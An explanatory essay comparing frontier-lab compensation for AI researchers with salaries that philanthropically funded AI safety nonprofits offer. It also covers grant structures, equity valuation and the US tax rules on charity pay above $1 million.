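# Can philanthropic AI safety funders afford market-rate pay for elite researchers?

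## What does market-rate pay for an AI safety researcher mean?

AI safety research is technical work on keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes testing whether a model deceives its users and designing ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Some safety researchers work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Others work at nonprofits and universities, where much of the funding for their work comes from safety funders, which are foundations, funds and donor advisers that give money to reduce risks from advanced AI. The largest safety funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

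"Market-rate pay" can mean sums that differ by a factor of thirty, and "afford" also has more than one meaning. Labs and nonprofits recruit from overlapping pools of people, and press reports in the summer of 2025 showed how much more labs can spend. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) relays a New York Times report that Meta agreed a package worth $250 million over four years with one 24-year-old researcher. Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in all of 2024, by the funder's own count in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Judging by those two figures, a charity could not hope to hire such a person.

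### Who pays whom

Philanthropic money passes from a donor to a funder to a grantee before it reaches a researcher. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion the organisation has given away so far, to all causes. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes the organisation as "outsourced foundation staff" for the couple's foundation, Good Ventures.

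Coefficient Giving's staff investigate proposals and recommend grants, but a separate legal entity awards the money. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists several such entities, including a public charity, the Good Ventures Foundation and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which a donor recommends gifts). Other donors also take part, and they can pay grantees themselves or leave the contracts and payments to Coefficient Giving, according to its *Custom grant portfolios*. A yearly total for Coefficient Giving may therefore include money from several sources.

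The grantee, the organisation that receives the grant, employs the researcher and sets the salary. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* lists a typical grant of $828,049 to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, for staff salaries and other operating costs. Such a grant goes into the institute's budget, and the institute pays its staff from that budget.

A safety funder doesn't set researchers' salaries, but it has a good deal of influence over what grantees can offer because it decides which budgets to accept. In its 2026 update, Coefficient Giving wrote that it often encourages its strongest grantees to consider larger budgets, including "higher salaries to compete for top talent", but that it expected to keep refusing many proposals, even good ones. A nonprofit director who wants to offer a researcher $800,000 has to believe that a grantmaker will approve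 a budget that includes that salary. In practice, whether funders can afford market-rate pay is a question of whether they will approve such budgets.

### What a lab package contains

Lab pay has several parts, but job postings give figures only for base salary. OpenAI's *People Research Scientist*, an ordinary posting, lists a salary range and notes that total pay also includes equity and, for eligible employees, performance bonuses, but gives no amount for either.

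The parts of pay that job postings give no figure for can be much larger than the parts they do. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal figures for 2025 that cover roughly 4,000 employees. The $1.5 million is a mean, so a few very large awards may account for much of it, but it is still several times the base salary in most of OpenAI's research postings.

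Bonuses can be one-time or regular. CTech, also drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI gave members of its research and engineering teams one-time bonuses in August 2025, some worth several million dollars each. Part of a sign-on payment may only replace what the recruit gives up by leaving their old job. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta's offers in 2025 included both large cash bonuses and compensation for equity that people forfeited by quitting their old employer.

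Equity means shares in the employer, or rights to shares. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, and a restricted stock unit is a promise of shares once certain conditions are met. Employees usually come to own their equity by staying for a set period, on a schedule called vesting, and lose any unvested part if they leave early. Labs also compete on vesting terms. OpenAI dropped a six-month wait before new employees' equity begins to vest, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*.

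Much of the value of equity pay can depend on vesting. According to Anthropic's stock market filing of October 2026, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), the company's outstanding options had a paper value of $98.2 billion at the end of June. Holders could already exercise options worth $50.1 billion of that, and the rest, nearly half, was still conditional. Equity can also bring large gains to those who stay. According to the same filing, holders of these options pay $2.89 a share on average, and in April 2026 selected shareholders had a chance to sell at $25.91. The market rate for a new recruit can therefore be very different from the sum that a long-serving colleague in the same job would give up by leaving.

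Nonprofits have no equity to give, so a grantee that wanted to match a lab's package would have to pay all of it in cash. A lab that pays in shares spends no cash on them; the cost falls on existing shareholders, who each end up with a smaller fraction of the company. Fore puts OpenAI's stock awards at about 46% of its annual revenue, which would be an extraordinary wage bill in cash. Cash is safer for the researcher, though. Axios points out that much of the value of Meta's offers could vanish if the company's share price fell. A cautious researcher might accept a salary well below the face value of the stock, while one who expects the shares to multiply would want more than face value.

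Pay offers and funders' budgets also need to be compared over the same period. Newspapers usually print the headline package, which is the total reported value over all the years of the offer, including conditional payments. The $250 million offer covers four years, while Open Philanthropy's $168 million in commitments covers only 2024. The full package is about one and a half times those commitments, but the annualised pay of $62.5 million is 37% of them. Actual payments may vary from year to year. Up to $100 million could reportedly arrive in the first year, which would leave about $50 million for each of the other three.

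The funder's yearly totals count commitments, which can also run for longer than a year. In 2026 Coefficient Giving staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety nonprofit, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. If the total includes the full value of such grants in the year of approval, as the word "committed" suggests, a funder that promised an elite researcher four years of pay would count the full $250 million in the first year. Annualised pay is the right measure of what a year of someone's work costs, but the headline package is closer to what a funder would have to be ready to promise.

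### Three different markets

Market-rate pay here means what a frontier lab would pay the same person, including equity, for the job they could get there, so the amount depends on which job that is.

Ordinary research staff are the engineers and scientists who build and train a lab's models. In August 2026, Anthropic's job listing *Research Engineer, RL Engineering* (2025) offered a salary of $500,000 to $850,000 for work on the systems behind reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good outputs. Base salaries for research scientists at OpenAI ranged from $245,000 to $685,000 in the visa data used in Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make*. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that most frontier-lab researchers make about $1 million a year, including equity. This is a rough figure based on data for two grades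 of OpenAI researcher from Levels.fyi, a site that collects pay data. It looks low given that the average stock award alone is $1.5 million, but that average includes senior people with very large awards, and Epoch AI's two grades probably do not. Together, the two figures seem to put total pay at $1 million to $2 million a year.

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* posting listed a salary of $350,000 to $500,000 in March 2026. OpenAI listed $295,000 to $500,000 for *Researcher, Alignment* in June and $380,000 to $500,000 for *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* in September. All three jobs also come with equity, in amounts the labs don't publish. The top salaries are well below the $850,000 for Anthropic's reinforcement learning job, but a few postings for different jobs, some of them months apart, are weak evidence that labs pay less for safety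 work. There is also reason to doubt that any discount could grow very large, because OpenAI's agent safety job requires no previous experience in safety or alignment, and people who can get it can often get non-safety jobs too.

A job like these is probably the realistic alternative for most researchers at safety nonprofits, so the pay in these postings, plus equity, comes closest to a market rate for AI safety research specifically.

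Elite researchers are the small group for whom labs bid individually, far above their ordinary pay bands. Epoch AI estimates their pay at more than $30 million a year, but the estimate rests on news reports, some of which Meta disputes, and is best read as an order of magnitude. On any reading, they earn far more than everyone else. A safety researcher at a lab who earned $500,000 in salary and also received OpenAI's full average stock award would make $2 million a year. The $250 million package, annualised, is still about 31 times as much. At the low end, Epoch AI puts a university postdoc's pay at about $50,000.

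It is not clear that any safety researcher is in the elite market. Axios lists more than a dozen people Meta targeted in 2025, describing them by the models they had worked on and the companies or teams they had run. It describes none of them as a safety specialist. So $62.5 million a year is roughly what a grantee would have to pay to match a lab's bid for someone known for making AI more capable, who would then have to switch to safety research. It is not the going rate for safety research itself. Some people think such a hire would be very valuable, but it is a different proposal from paying an alignment researcher what Anthropic would pay, and a funder could sensibly accept one and reject the other.

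### Three meanings of "afford"

In the plainest sense, funders can afford market-rate pay if they have the cash to cover it. Testing this means comparing the cost of that pay with the money available for AI safety, rather than with a funder's total budget. Semafor reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, but that figure also covers global health, animal welfare and other causes, and a donor who gave for malaria nets has not agreed to pay for machine learning researchers. The part that goes to AI safety has also grown severalfold since 2024, so a comparison that was fair in the summer of 2025 may now be badly out of date.

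A funder that can afford a market-rate salary for one year may be unable to promise it for several. Redwood's funding covers two years and Epoch AI's covers three, while Meta's package covers four. A researcher who resigns to take a grant-funded job gives up unvested equity immediately and cannot count on getting the same terms back if the grant runs out. Whether the funding continues into a fourth year depends on the donors' wealth and on their priorities staying the same. Coefficient Giving is planning for a possible wave of new philanthropic money, but writes that nobody can yet tell how much will come or when.

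Finally, a funder could have the money, be able to promise it, and still think that it would do more good elsewhere. Paying a salary displaces the grant that the funder would otherwise have made with the same money or staff time. Staff time may well be the scarcer of the two. Coefficient Giving names it as the main constraint on its impact. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by one of its employees, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, and that most of this capital is waiting on a tiny number of advisers who can vet projects. The post also advertises jobs on the employee's own team, which is a reason for some caution. If the claim is right, a salary of several million dollars that takes a grantmaker a few days to approve would displace less grantmaking than its size suggests.

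Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new safety organisations, describes top talent as the bottleneck to progress. Scarcity usually raises pay, but the call also asks for people who "care more about solving big problems than making big profits". Coefficient Giving seems to hope that at least some of the people it most wants will accept less than a lab would pay them.

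## How much do AI labs pay their top researchers?

The best-known figures for top researchers' pay come from a few months in 2025, when Meta was hiring a new research team. Its Llama 4 model had met a tepid reception, and *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) describes the recruiting as an attempt to catch up with OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Meta declined to comment on individual packages, according to Axios, so the sums in the press come from rivals or from unnamed people who knew about the deals. Meta disputes several of the figures.

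### Meta's offers in the summer of 2025

On 12 June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its new superintelligence lab. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was contacting researchers himself that month. According to 이's retrospective in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*, Zuckerberg later told investors that superintelligence research needed the smallest group that could hold the whole system in their heads. A company that wants such a small team can spend a great deal on each member.

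The early numbers came from outside Meta. Fortune (2025) reported a claim by the investor Deedy Das that Zuckerberg was personally offering people at big labs more than $10 million a year in "cold hard liquid money". Days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered many of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, plus even more than that in yearly pay. Taken literally, that is over $500 million per person across four years, far more than reporters later found in Meta's offers to OpenAI staff. Altman was talking about a competitor, and The Decoder (2025) raises the possibility that he wanted to disrupt Meta's recruiting by pushing the company into bigger offers.

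Lucas Beyer, whom Meta had just hired from OpenAI's Zurich office along with two colleagues, denied receiving a $100 million signing bonus. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, called Altman's statements "dishonest" in an internal meeting that leaked to The Verge. But he confirmed that Meta had made some very large offers, which he said went to a small group of senior people and were more complicated than a cash bonus. His disagreement with Altman was about how many people had received such offers, and in what form. Bosworth was speaking to employees who mostly earned far less than the new recruits, so he had his own reason to play the numbers down.

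At the start of July, Wired reported that Meta had offered packages of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year, and that at least ten such offers had gone to OpenAI employees. Wired's sources also said that the first year's stock vested immediately, according to OODA Loop. This could explain part of the dispute, because $100 million in shares that vest at once is very close to a signing bonus for the recruit, yet Meta could truthfully say that it wasn't offering a signing bonus of that size. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that the "size and structure" of the packages had been misrepresented, but his statement included no figures.

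The $300 million offer is evidence of what Meta was willing to spend on the people it wanted most, but not of what its new researchers were earning. The technology writer Siegler cites a report that none of the OpenAI staff who had moved to Meta by then had received that offer.

There is better evidence for Ruoming Pang, who led the Apple team that built its foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its AI products. Meta confirmed on 7 July that it had hired him. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that the offer was worth more than $200 million over several years (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million*). Apple did not try to match it. If "several" means four, that is about $50 million a year, which fits Bloomberg's description of the offer as "tens of millions of dollars per year".

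Pang might never receive all of this money. TipRanks, summarising Bloomberg, describes packages at the new lab as a base salary, a signing bonus and Meta shares, with shares the largest part. Much of the value depended on performance targets and years of service, and people could lose some of it if they left early or the stock did badly. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* adds that Meta may vary payouts with its share price. Bloomberg's account is compatible with Wired's if the first year's shares vested immediately and the rest did not.

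Pang also managed a team of 50 to 60 people at Apple, at least three of whom followed him to Meta. Some of the $200 million was presumably for his ability to run such a team and attract colleagues, so the figure overstates what Meta would pay for one person's research alone.

The $250 million package went to Matt Deitke, who had worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab in Seattle, before he helped found the startup Vercept. Meta first offered him about $125 million in stock and cash over four years, according to The Star's *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025), which reprints the opening of the New York Times story. Deitke confirmed to the news site GeekWire that Zuckerberg had approached him and that an offer followed, but Benzinga's quotations from the interview include no amount, so the sum rests on the Times's reporting. Vercept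 had raised $16 million from investors, about a quarter of Deitke's annualised pay.

The Wall Street Journal reported an even larger offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab. It could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years, or at most $250 million a year. Stone called the report "inaccurate and ridiculous". *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Tulloch initially declined and joined Meta a few months later, but it does not give the terms of the deal. The $1.5 billion is a poor guide to what anyone earns, because Meta denied the report and the maximum depended on future events.

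### How rivals responded

OpenAI did not try to pay all its staff what Meta was offering a few people, but Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff in a memo that executives were "recalibrating" pay and looking for new ways to reward top people. In June, Fortune (2025) had already described large retention bonuses at the top AI companies, along with noncompete agreements, which stop employees from joining a competitor for a time.

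Reports differ on the size of OpenAI's bonuses. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites the Wall Street Journal for retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, while CTech reports that some of the August 2025 awards were worth several million. Both amounts are far smaller than Deitke's package. But OpenAI gave such awards across its research and engineering teams, so they probably raised the typical researcher's pay more than the few nine-figure offers did.

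Elon Musk's xAI hired over a dozen researchers and engineers from Meta, and Microsoft hired more than 20 people from Google. Musk called Meta's offers "insane" and told recruits that xAI's equity had more room to grow.

Meta doesn't account for the whole rise in pay, though. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's stock-based pay grew more than fivefold in 2024, to $4.4 billion, before Zuckerberg made any of these calls. An average of $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees implies a total of about $6 billion for 2025, so most of the increase had already happened by the end of 2024.

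### The ordinary top of the market

The Financial Times reported in 2025 that senior AI research scientists could expect $3 million to $7 million a year and that some top engineers earned more than $10 million, according to TechSpot. That was about 50% more than in 2022. Mid-level AI engineers at large technology companies received between $500,000 and $2 million in total pay, while senior software engineers without AI experience typically had base salaries of $180,000 to $220,000.

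The Financial Times drew these ranges from recruiters and data on recent job moves. Both sources probably skew high, because people tend to move for higher pay, and recruiters see those who move rather than those who stay. The ranges are still more useful for this question than Meta's largest offers, because they describe a group rather than an individual. Recruiters estimate that 1,000 to 2,000 people worldwide have built and deployed a foundation model. The ten or so offers to OpenAI staff that Wired reported would amount to about 1% of that group at most.

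Company accounts offer a check that doesn't depend on anonymous sources. British companies must file theirs publicly, and Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) examines the 2025 accounts of OpenAI's London subsidiary. The subsidiary had an average of 110 employees, who together received $116.6 million in wages and $225.1 million in shares. Including pensions and other benefits, compensation averaged about $3.1 million per employee, up from $1.47 million the year before.

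These figures are means, and the office also employs people in sales, marketing and government affairs. Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido* notes, citing The Guardian, that the best packages go to the researchers who build the leading models. The share figure is the cost the company booked for staff equity that year, not money that anyone received, as Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* explains. Even so, an average of $3.1 million across a whole office makes the Financial Times range for senior researchers easy to believe.

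It is harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate that most researchers at frontier labs make about $1 million. Seniority probably explains much of the difference, since $1 million is well within the Financial Times range for mid-level engineers.

Epoch AI's figure for superstars, more than $30 million a year, is based on reports of offers like Meta's, so it does not independently confirm them. The figure is cautious, at about half of Deitke's annualised pay and perhaps 60% of Pang's. Some caution makes sense because so much of the money is in shares and depends on targets. The essay attributes the pay gap between superstars and their colleagues partly to the size of the market, since a slight edge in ability can be worth a great deal in a very large one. Among other reasons, it also lists the trade secrets that top researchers know and the teams that many of them manage.

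### What safety jobs at labs pay

Posted salaries for safety work are much lower. OpenAI advertises a job in alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend, at $295,000 to $500,000. Another, *Researcher, Alignment Science*, pays $250,000 to $445,000 and includes training models to report their own mistakes honestly. Both ranges exclude equity.

Estimates of what the equity adds vary with the method used. Adding OpenAI's average stock award of $1.5 million brings the alignment researcher's total to between $1.8 million and $2 million. That is probably too high for an ordinary recruit, because senior people's awards raise the average so much.

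Another method uses the London accounts, in which employees received about $1.93 in shares for every dollar of wages. Applying that ratio to the alignment researcher's salary adds roughly $570,000 to $965,000, for a total of about $870,000 to $1.5 million. This estimate could be somewhat low. Wages in London averaged $1.06 million per employee, far above the salaries in the postings, most likely because they include the one-time bonuses of August 2025. If so, the ratio of shares to base salary alone would be higher than 1.93.

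Epoch AI puts a typical frontier-lab researcher's total pay at $1 million, which implies $500,000 to $700,000 in equity on a salary of $300,000 to $500,000. Meta's pay is structured similarly. Lutz puts the top base salary for its research engineers at $440,000 and writes that stock and bonuses can bring the total to two or three times that, which would be $880,000 to $1.3 million.

Equity therefore seems to add between $500,000 and $1.5 million a year, bringing total pay across the two OpenAI jobs to about $750,000 to $2 million. The lower half of that range is more plausible for a new hire. These estimates assume that labs give safety staff equity on the same terms as other researchers, and pay would be lower if the terms were less generous.

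On most of these estimates, a researcher who chose a grantee's $450,000 salary over a lab's offer would give up at least half of their pay. A grantee that looked only at the lab's job posting could easily miss this and believe it had matched the offer.

### How pay changed in 2026

Hard evidence about pay in 2026 is still scarce because companies file their accounts after the year ends. The clearest change was a rise in the value of equity that employees already held. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a $500 billion valuation. Investors in a March 2026 funding round valued the company at $852 billion, according to Dagens PS, a rise of 70% in about five months.

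An employee might have been due $1.5 million in shares, at the October price, in each of four years. If they had already received the first year's shares, the remaining $4.5 million would have grown to as much as $7.7 million by March, without any new offer or pay rise. The gain was probably smaller, because valuations after a funding round usually include the new investors' money. If this one did, the price of each share rose by less than 70%.

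Early employees at Anthropic did better. Someone with 100,000 options would have gained $2.3 million, based on the average option price and the April sale price in the company's filing. If some of the options had not yet vested, part of that gain would depend on staying at the company.

New recruits don't benefit from a rising valuation in the same way, because labs commonly set equity awards in dollars and convert them into shares at the current price. A higher valuation therefore means fewer shares for the same award, and it widens the gap between what a new recruit costs and what a long-serving colleague would give up by leaving.

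OpenAI employees also can't spend most of these gains yet. Until the company lists on a stock exchange, they can in practice sell shares only at special sales like the one in 2025. OpenAI filed for a listing in June 2026, but Altman said in September that it would not happen that year because work on AI safety had to progress further first. If the company's valuation falls before the listing, their shares will be worth less.

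新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, relays investor Jason Calacanis's claim on the All-In podcast that a new computer science graduate was offered $40 million in Anthropic equity over four years. At $10 million a year, the offer would exceed the usual range for senior researchers in 2025. This is a secondhand anecdote about one unnamed person, so it is not enough to show that the whole market has moved that far.

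Epoch AI expects pay at the very top to keep rising, and suggests that even $100 million a year might eventually not be enough. The essay bases this forecast on an economic argument and cites no new offers to support it. The safest reading for 2026 is that existing employees became much more expensive to hire away, while pay for new recruits is uncertain.

### Four levels of pay

Deitke's annualised package is 9 to 21 times the pay of senior researchers in the Financial Times range, who earn several times as much as a typical safety recruit. The table compares these pay levels. The four-year column assumes constant pay, so its totals can be compared with headline packages.

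| Level | Pay per year | Over four years | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at OpenAI | $250,000–500,000 in salary; about $750,000–2 million with estimated equity | $1–2 million in salary; about $3–8 million with equity | Salaries from OpenAI's postings; equity estimated from broader pay data |
| Senior AI researcher, 2025 | $3–7 million, with some above $10 million | $12–28 million | Recruiters and data on job moves, reported by the Financial Times and relayed by TechSpot |
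| Superstar researcher, 2026 | More than $30 million | More than $120 million | Epoch AI's estimate from news reports |
| Matt Deitke's package, 2025 | $62.5 million | $250 million | New York Times report, relayed by Axios; Meta has not confirmed the amount |

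## How much do safety nonprofits pay, and how much may they pay?

In 2026, American safety nonprofits advertised research jobs at salaries from $100,000 to $930,000 a year. The highest figure is above the $850,000 maximum salary for Anthropic's reinforcement learning engineers, but Anthropic also offers equity, which a nonprofit can't. Most nonprofits pay far less than $930,000. US tax law would let them pay much more, though it makes salaries above $1 million more expensive for a charity than for a lab.

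### Advertised salaries

FAR.AI in Berkeley and the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco both run experiments on language models and publish the results. METR, also in Berkeley, measures what AI systems can do on their own and has begun sending staff into labs to investigate incidents. Transluce builds tools for understanding and debugging AI systems. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to behave well. Apollo operated under a charity's sponsorship until 2026 and is now a for-profit company.

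The salaries in the table come from six job adverts: FAR.AI's *Research Engineer*, the Center for AI Safety's *Research Engineer/Scientist*, Apollo Research's *Research Scientist (Control)*, Transluce's *Research Scientist/Research Engineer*, and METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* (2026) and *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*. Most are copies on job boards, so the dates are approximate.

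| Employer | Job | Salary per year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Research engineer | $100,000–190,000 | March 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety | Research engineer or scientist | $140,000–200,000 | July 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Research scientist, San Francisco | $204,000–385,000, plus equity | September 2026 |
| Transluce | Research scientist or engineer | $250,000–500,000 | About January 2025 |
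| METR | Researcher | $285,548–503,116 | June 2026 |
| METR | Cyberforensics investigator | $402,048–578,583 | August 2026 |

The Center for AI Safety looks for people with several papers at leading machine learning conferences or meaningful research contributions at a leading lab. Someone with that record could plausibly apply to Anthropic's alignment team instead. Anthropic advertises salaries of at least $350,000 for that team, before any equity, which is $150,000 more than the highest salary at the Center for AI Safety.

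FAR.AI's *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)* (2022) listed a pay range of $80,000 to $175,000. The maximum rose by only about 9% over the next four years, which is probably less than inflation. In industry, senior AI researchers' pay rose by about half between 2022 and 2025, according to the Financial Times's figures. FAR.AI offers senior engineers up to $250,000, and possibly more to exceptional candidates.

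METR's pay has stayed much closer to the labs'. METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000 in 2024. By March 2026, the range in its advert *Member of Technical Staff, Research* was $250,000 to $450,000, and by June the maximum had risen another 12%. METR also told applicants in March that it was open to paying "much higher" salaries to very experienced and exceptional researchers. An August advert for engineers who test new models, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, has almost the same range as the research job.

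METR promises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, and job adverts support this. The maximum advertised salary for a METR researcher is about the same as for an alignment researcher at Anthropic, and METR's maximum for a cyberforensics investigator is higher. But the promise covers only base salaries. In a general job advert, METR (2026) describes its pay as competitive with Bay Area technology jobs "excluding equity". Equity probably adds at least $500,000 a year for a safety researcher at a lab.

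Apollo Research pays £136,000 to £258,000 in London for the same job, and promises in its advert to "meaningfully raise salaries soon". This is some evidence that safety organisations feel pressure on pay even when they can offer shares. Redwood Research's *Careers* page gave no salaries in November 2026. Redwood's grant of more than $70 million over two years would allow high pay, but it also has to cover new staff and other costs, so it is weak evidence of what any one researcher earns.

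### Resolution's grant and pay bands

Resolution, a nonprofit that works on aligning AI systems much more capable than people, is the clearest case of a safety funder paying for salaries near lab levels. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a smaller alignment group, started it in 2026 under the name Sequent. At launch, it hoped to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million and to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

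Coefficient Giving then gave it $160 million, more than the top of that target. According to Resolution, the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, and Coefficient Giving will be its only funder to start with. The base grant is $108 million, which includes a small budget for grants to other researchers. The remaining $52 million depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing it needs. This condition partly protects Coefficient Giving from paying for researchers whom Resolution can't recruit.

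Resolution sets pay by level, on a ladder like those at large technology companies. The figures below come from its job-board listing *Research Engineer*. Its September 2026 advert *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* lists the same in-person salaries for scientists.

| Level | In person | Remote | Remote pay as a share of in-person pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $236,000 | $141,000 | 60% |
| 4 | $346,000 | $208,000 | 60% |
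| 5 | $451,000 | $270,000 | 60% |
| 6 | $670,000 | $402,000 | 60% |
| 7 | $930,000 | $738,000 | 79% |

Most new hires will earn far less than $930,000. Strong scientists who can carry a well-defined project from start to finish typically join at level 3 or 4, and someone who can lead a larger, less defined area of work would probably join at level 5. Resolution reserves the higher levels for exceptional candidates. It doesn't explain why the remote discount is smaller at level 7, but it may expect to compete internationally for its most senior people.

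Resolution pays philosophers on the same scale as engineers, and a philosopher who joined at level 3 would earn more than the top of the Center for AI Safety's salary range for researchers. Operations staff earn less, $198,000 according to Resolution's *Operations Staff*, which also mentions a plan to grow to more than 60 people in six months.

The grant comfortably covers those salaries. If Resolution had 60 employees and paid them $346,000 to $451,000 on average (levels 4 and 5), its payroll would be about $21 million to $27 million a year. The $108 million base would cover that for four to five years. The money would actually run out sooner, because Resolution also has to pay for benefits, payroll taxes and a lot of computing, but a funder clearly doesn't need to be unusually rich by 2026 standards to pay salaries of this size.

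Resolution says its pay is "well above nonprofit and academic norms" but won't match the equity at frontier labs. Its level 6 salary is $170,000 more than the maximum salary in safety job adverts from Anthropic and OpenAI. Including equity, a safety researcher at OpenAI probably receives $750,000 to $2 million in total. Resolution pays a level 5 recruit $451,000, which is well below that range, and a level 7 recruit $930,000, which is within it. It can't match the pay of senior researchers who work on making models more capable, because $930,000 is less than a third of the $3 million at which the Financial Times range for them begins.

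The grant also suggests what Coefficient Giving means when it encourages grantees to budget for higher salaries. In its September 2026 update, Coefficient Giving warned that not every organisation or idea should grow, but wrote that it wants to fund the teams it believes in "generously". The update sets no limit or target for pay, so grantees have to ask how much they can budget.

Asking Coefficient Giving for a large budget has become easier. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and Coefficient Giving made most of its catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million in 2026. A nonprofit director with a good reputation there could probably get approval for a budget that includes several $500,000 salaries. The director of a less favoured organisation may have no more freedom on pay than before.

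### The law on excessive pay

A US charity may pay reasonable compensation for work that serves its purpose, and no US law caps its salaries at a fixed amount. Paying people far more than their work is worth could endanger the charity's tax exemption. Section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code adds penalties for excessive pay to insiders at public charities, which include most research nonprofits.

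The penalties fall on individuals rather than on the charity. An insider who is paid too much must return the excess with interest and pay a tax of 25% of the excess. An insider who doesn't return it in time owes a further 200%. Managers who knowingly approved the payment owe 10% of the excess, up to $20,000 per transaction. If the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decided that $2 million of a research director's $5 million salary was excessive, the director would owe $500,000 in tax and have to return the $2 million with interest. Failing to return it in time could add $4 million in tax.

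The Treasury regulations under section 4958 define an insider, or "disqualified person", as someone who was in a position to exercise substantial influence over the charity's affairs at any time in the previous five years. Voting board members, chief executives, treasurers, finance chiefs and their close relatives always count. Whether anyone else counts depends on facts such as whether they founded the charity, control a substantial part of its budget, or manage a division that accounts for a substantial part of its activities or spending.

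A researcher who only does research is therefore usually not an insider, whatever their salary. But a funder would probably want an elite researcher to lead something. Resolution plans to have a handful of research directors with substantial autonomy over the agenda and hiring in their areas, and these directors could well count as insiders.

The regulations make an exception for first contracts. If a person was not an insider before signing, section 4958 doesn't apply to fixed payments under that contract, even if the job makes them an insider from their first day. The contract must state the amount or a formula for it. A charity that hires a research director from a lab at a fixed $5 million therefore faces little risk of these penalties under the initial contract. The risk rises when it renegotiates the director's pay, because by then the director is an insider.

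A board can protect itself in those cases by following a set procedure. The members who approve the pay must have no conflict of interest and must approve it in advance. They must obtain and rely on suitable data about comparable pay, and record their reasons when they make the decision. If they do all this, the IRS must presume the pay is reasonable unless it has sufficient contrary evidence.

A safety nonprofit can use salaries at for-profit AI labs to justify its own, because the regulations define reasonable compensation as what similar enterprises would ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances, whether or not those enterprises pay tax. Suitable evidence includes independent salary surveys and written offers from similar institutions that want to hire the same person. A written offer from Anthropic would be especially useful.

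A lab with tens of billions of dollars in revenue isn't obviously "similar" to a research charity with 60 employees, so the charity's board would have to argue that the jobs are alike even though the employers aren't. That argument is fairly easy to make for alignment research, because labs and charities hire people to do much the same work. Survey data on senior AI researchers might support paying $5 million to someone who leads a major research programme. Deitke's $250 million package would be a poor comparison, because the figure comes from a newspaper report and the job was to help a company build products.

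### The tax on pay above $1 million

A charity that follows this procedure can still owe a separate tax on an employee's pay above $1 million in a year, even if the pay is entirely reasonable. Congress created this tax in 2017 under section 4960 of the tax code and set it at the corporate tax rate, currently 21%, as Ropes & Gray's *IRS Announces Intent to Issue Regulations on Expanded Executive Compensation Excise Tax* (2026) explains. The National Law Review notes that the employer pays the tax, so it doesn't reduce the researcher's salary.

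A charity that pays a $5 million salary owes $840,000 in tax on the $4 million above the threshold, which brings its total cost to $5.84 million. A charity with exactly $5 million for one person could offer a salary of about $4.3 million and would need the rest for the tax. A lab pays no such tax on the same researcher. If a charity tried to match Deitke's annualised pay of $62.5 million in cash, the tax would be about $12.9 million a year.

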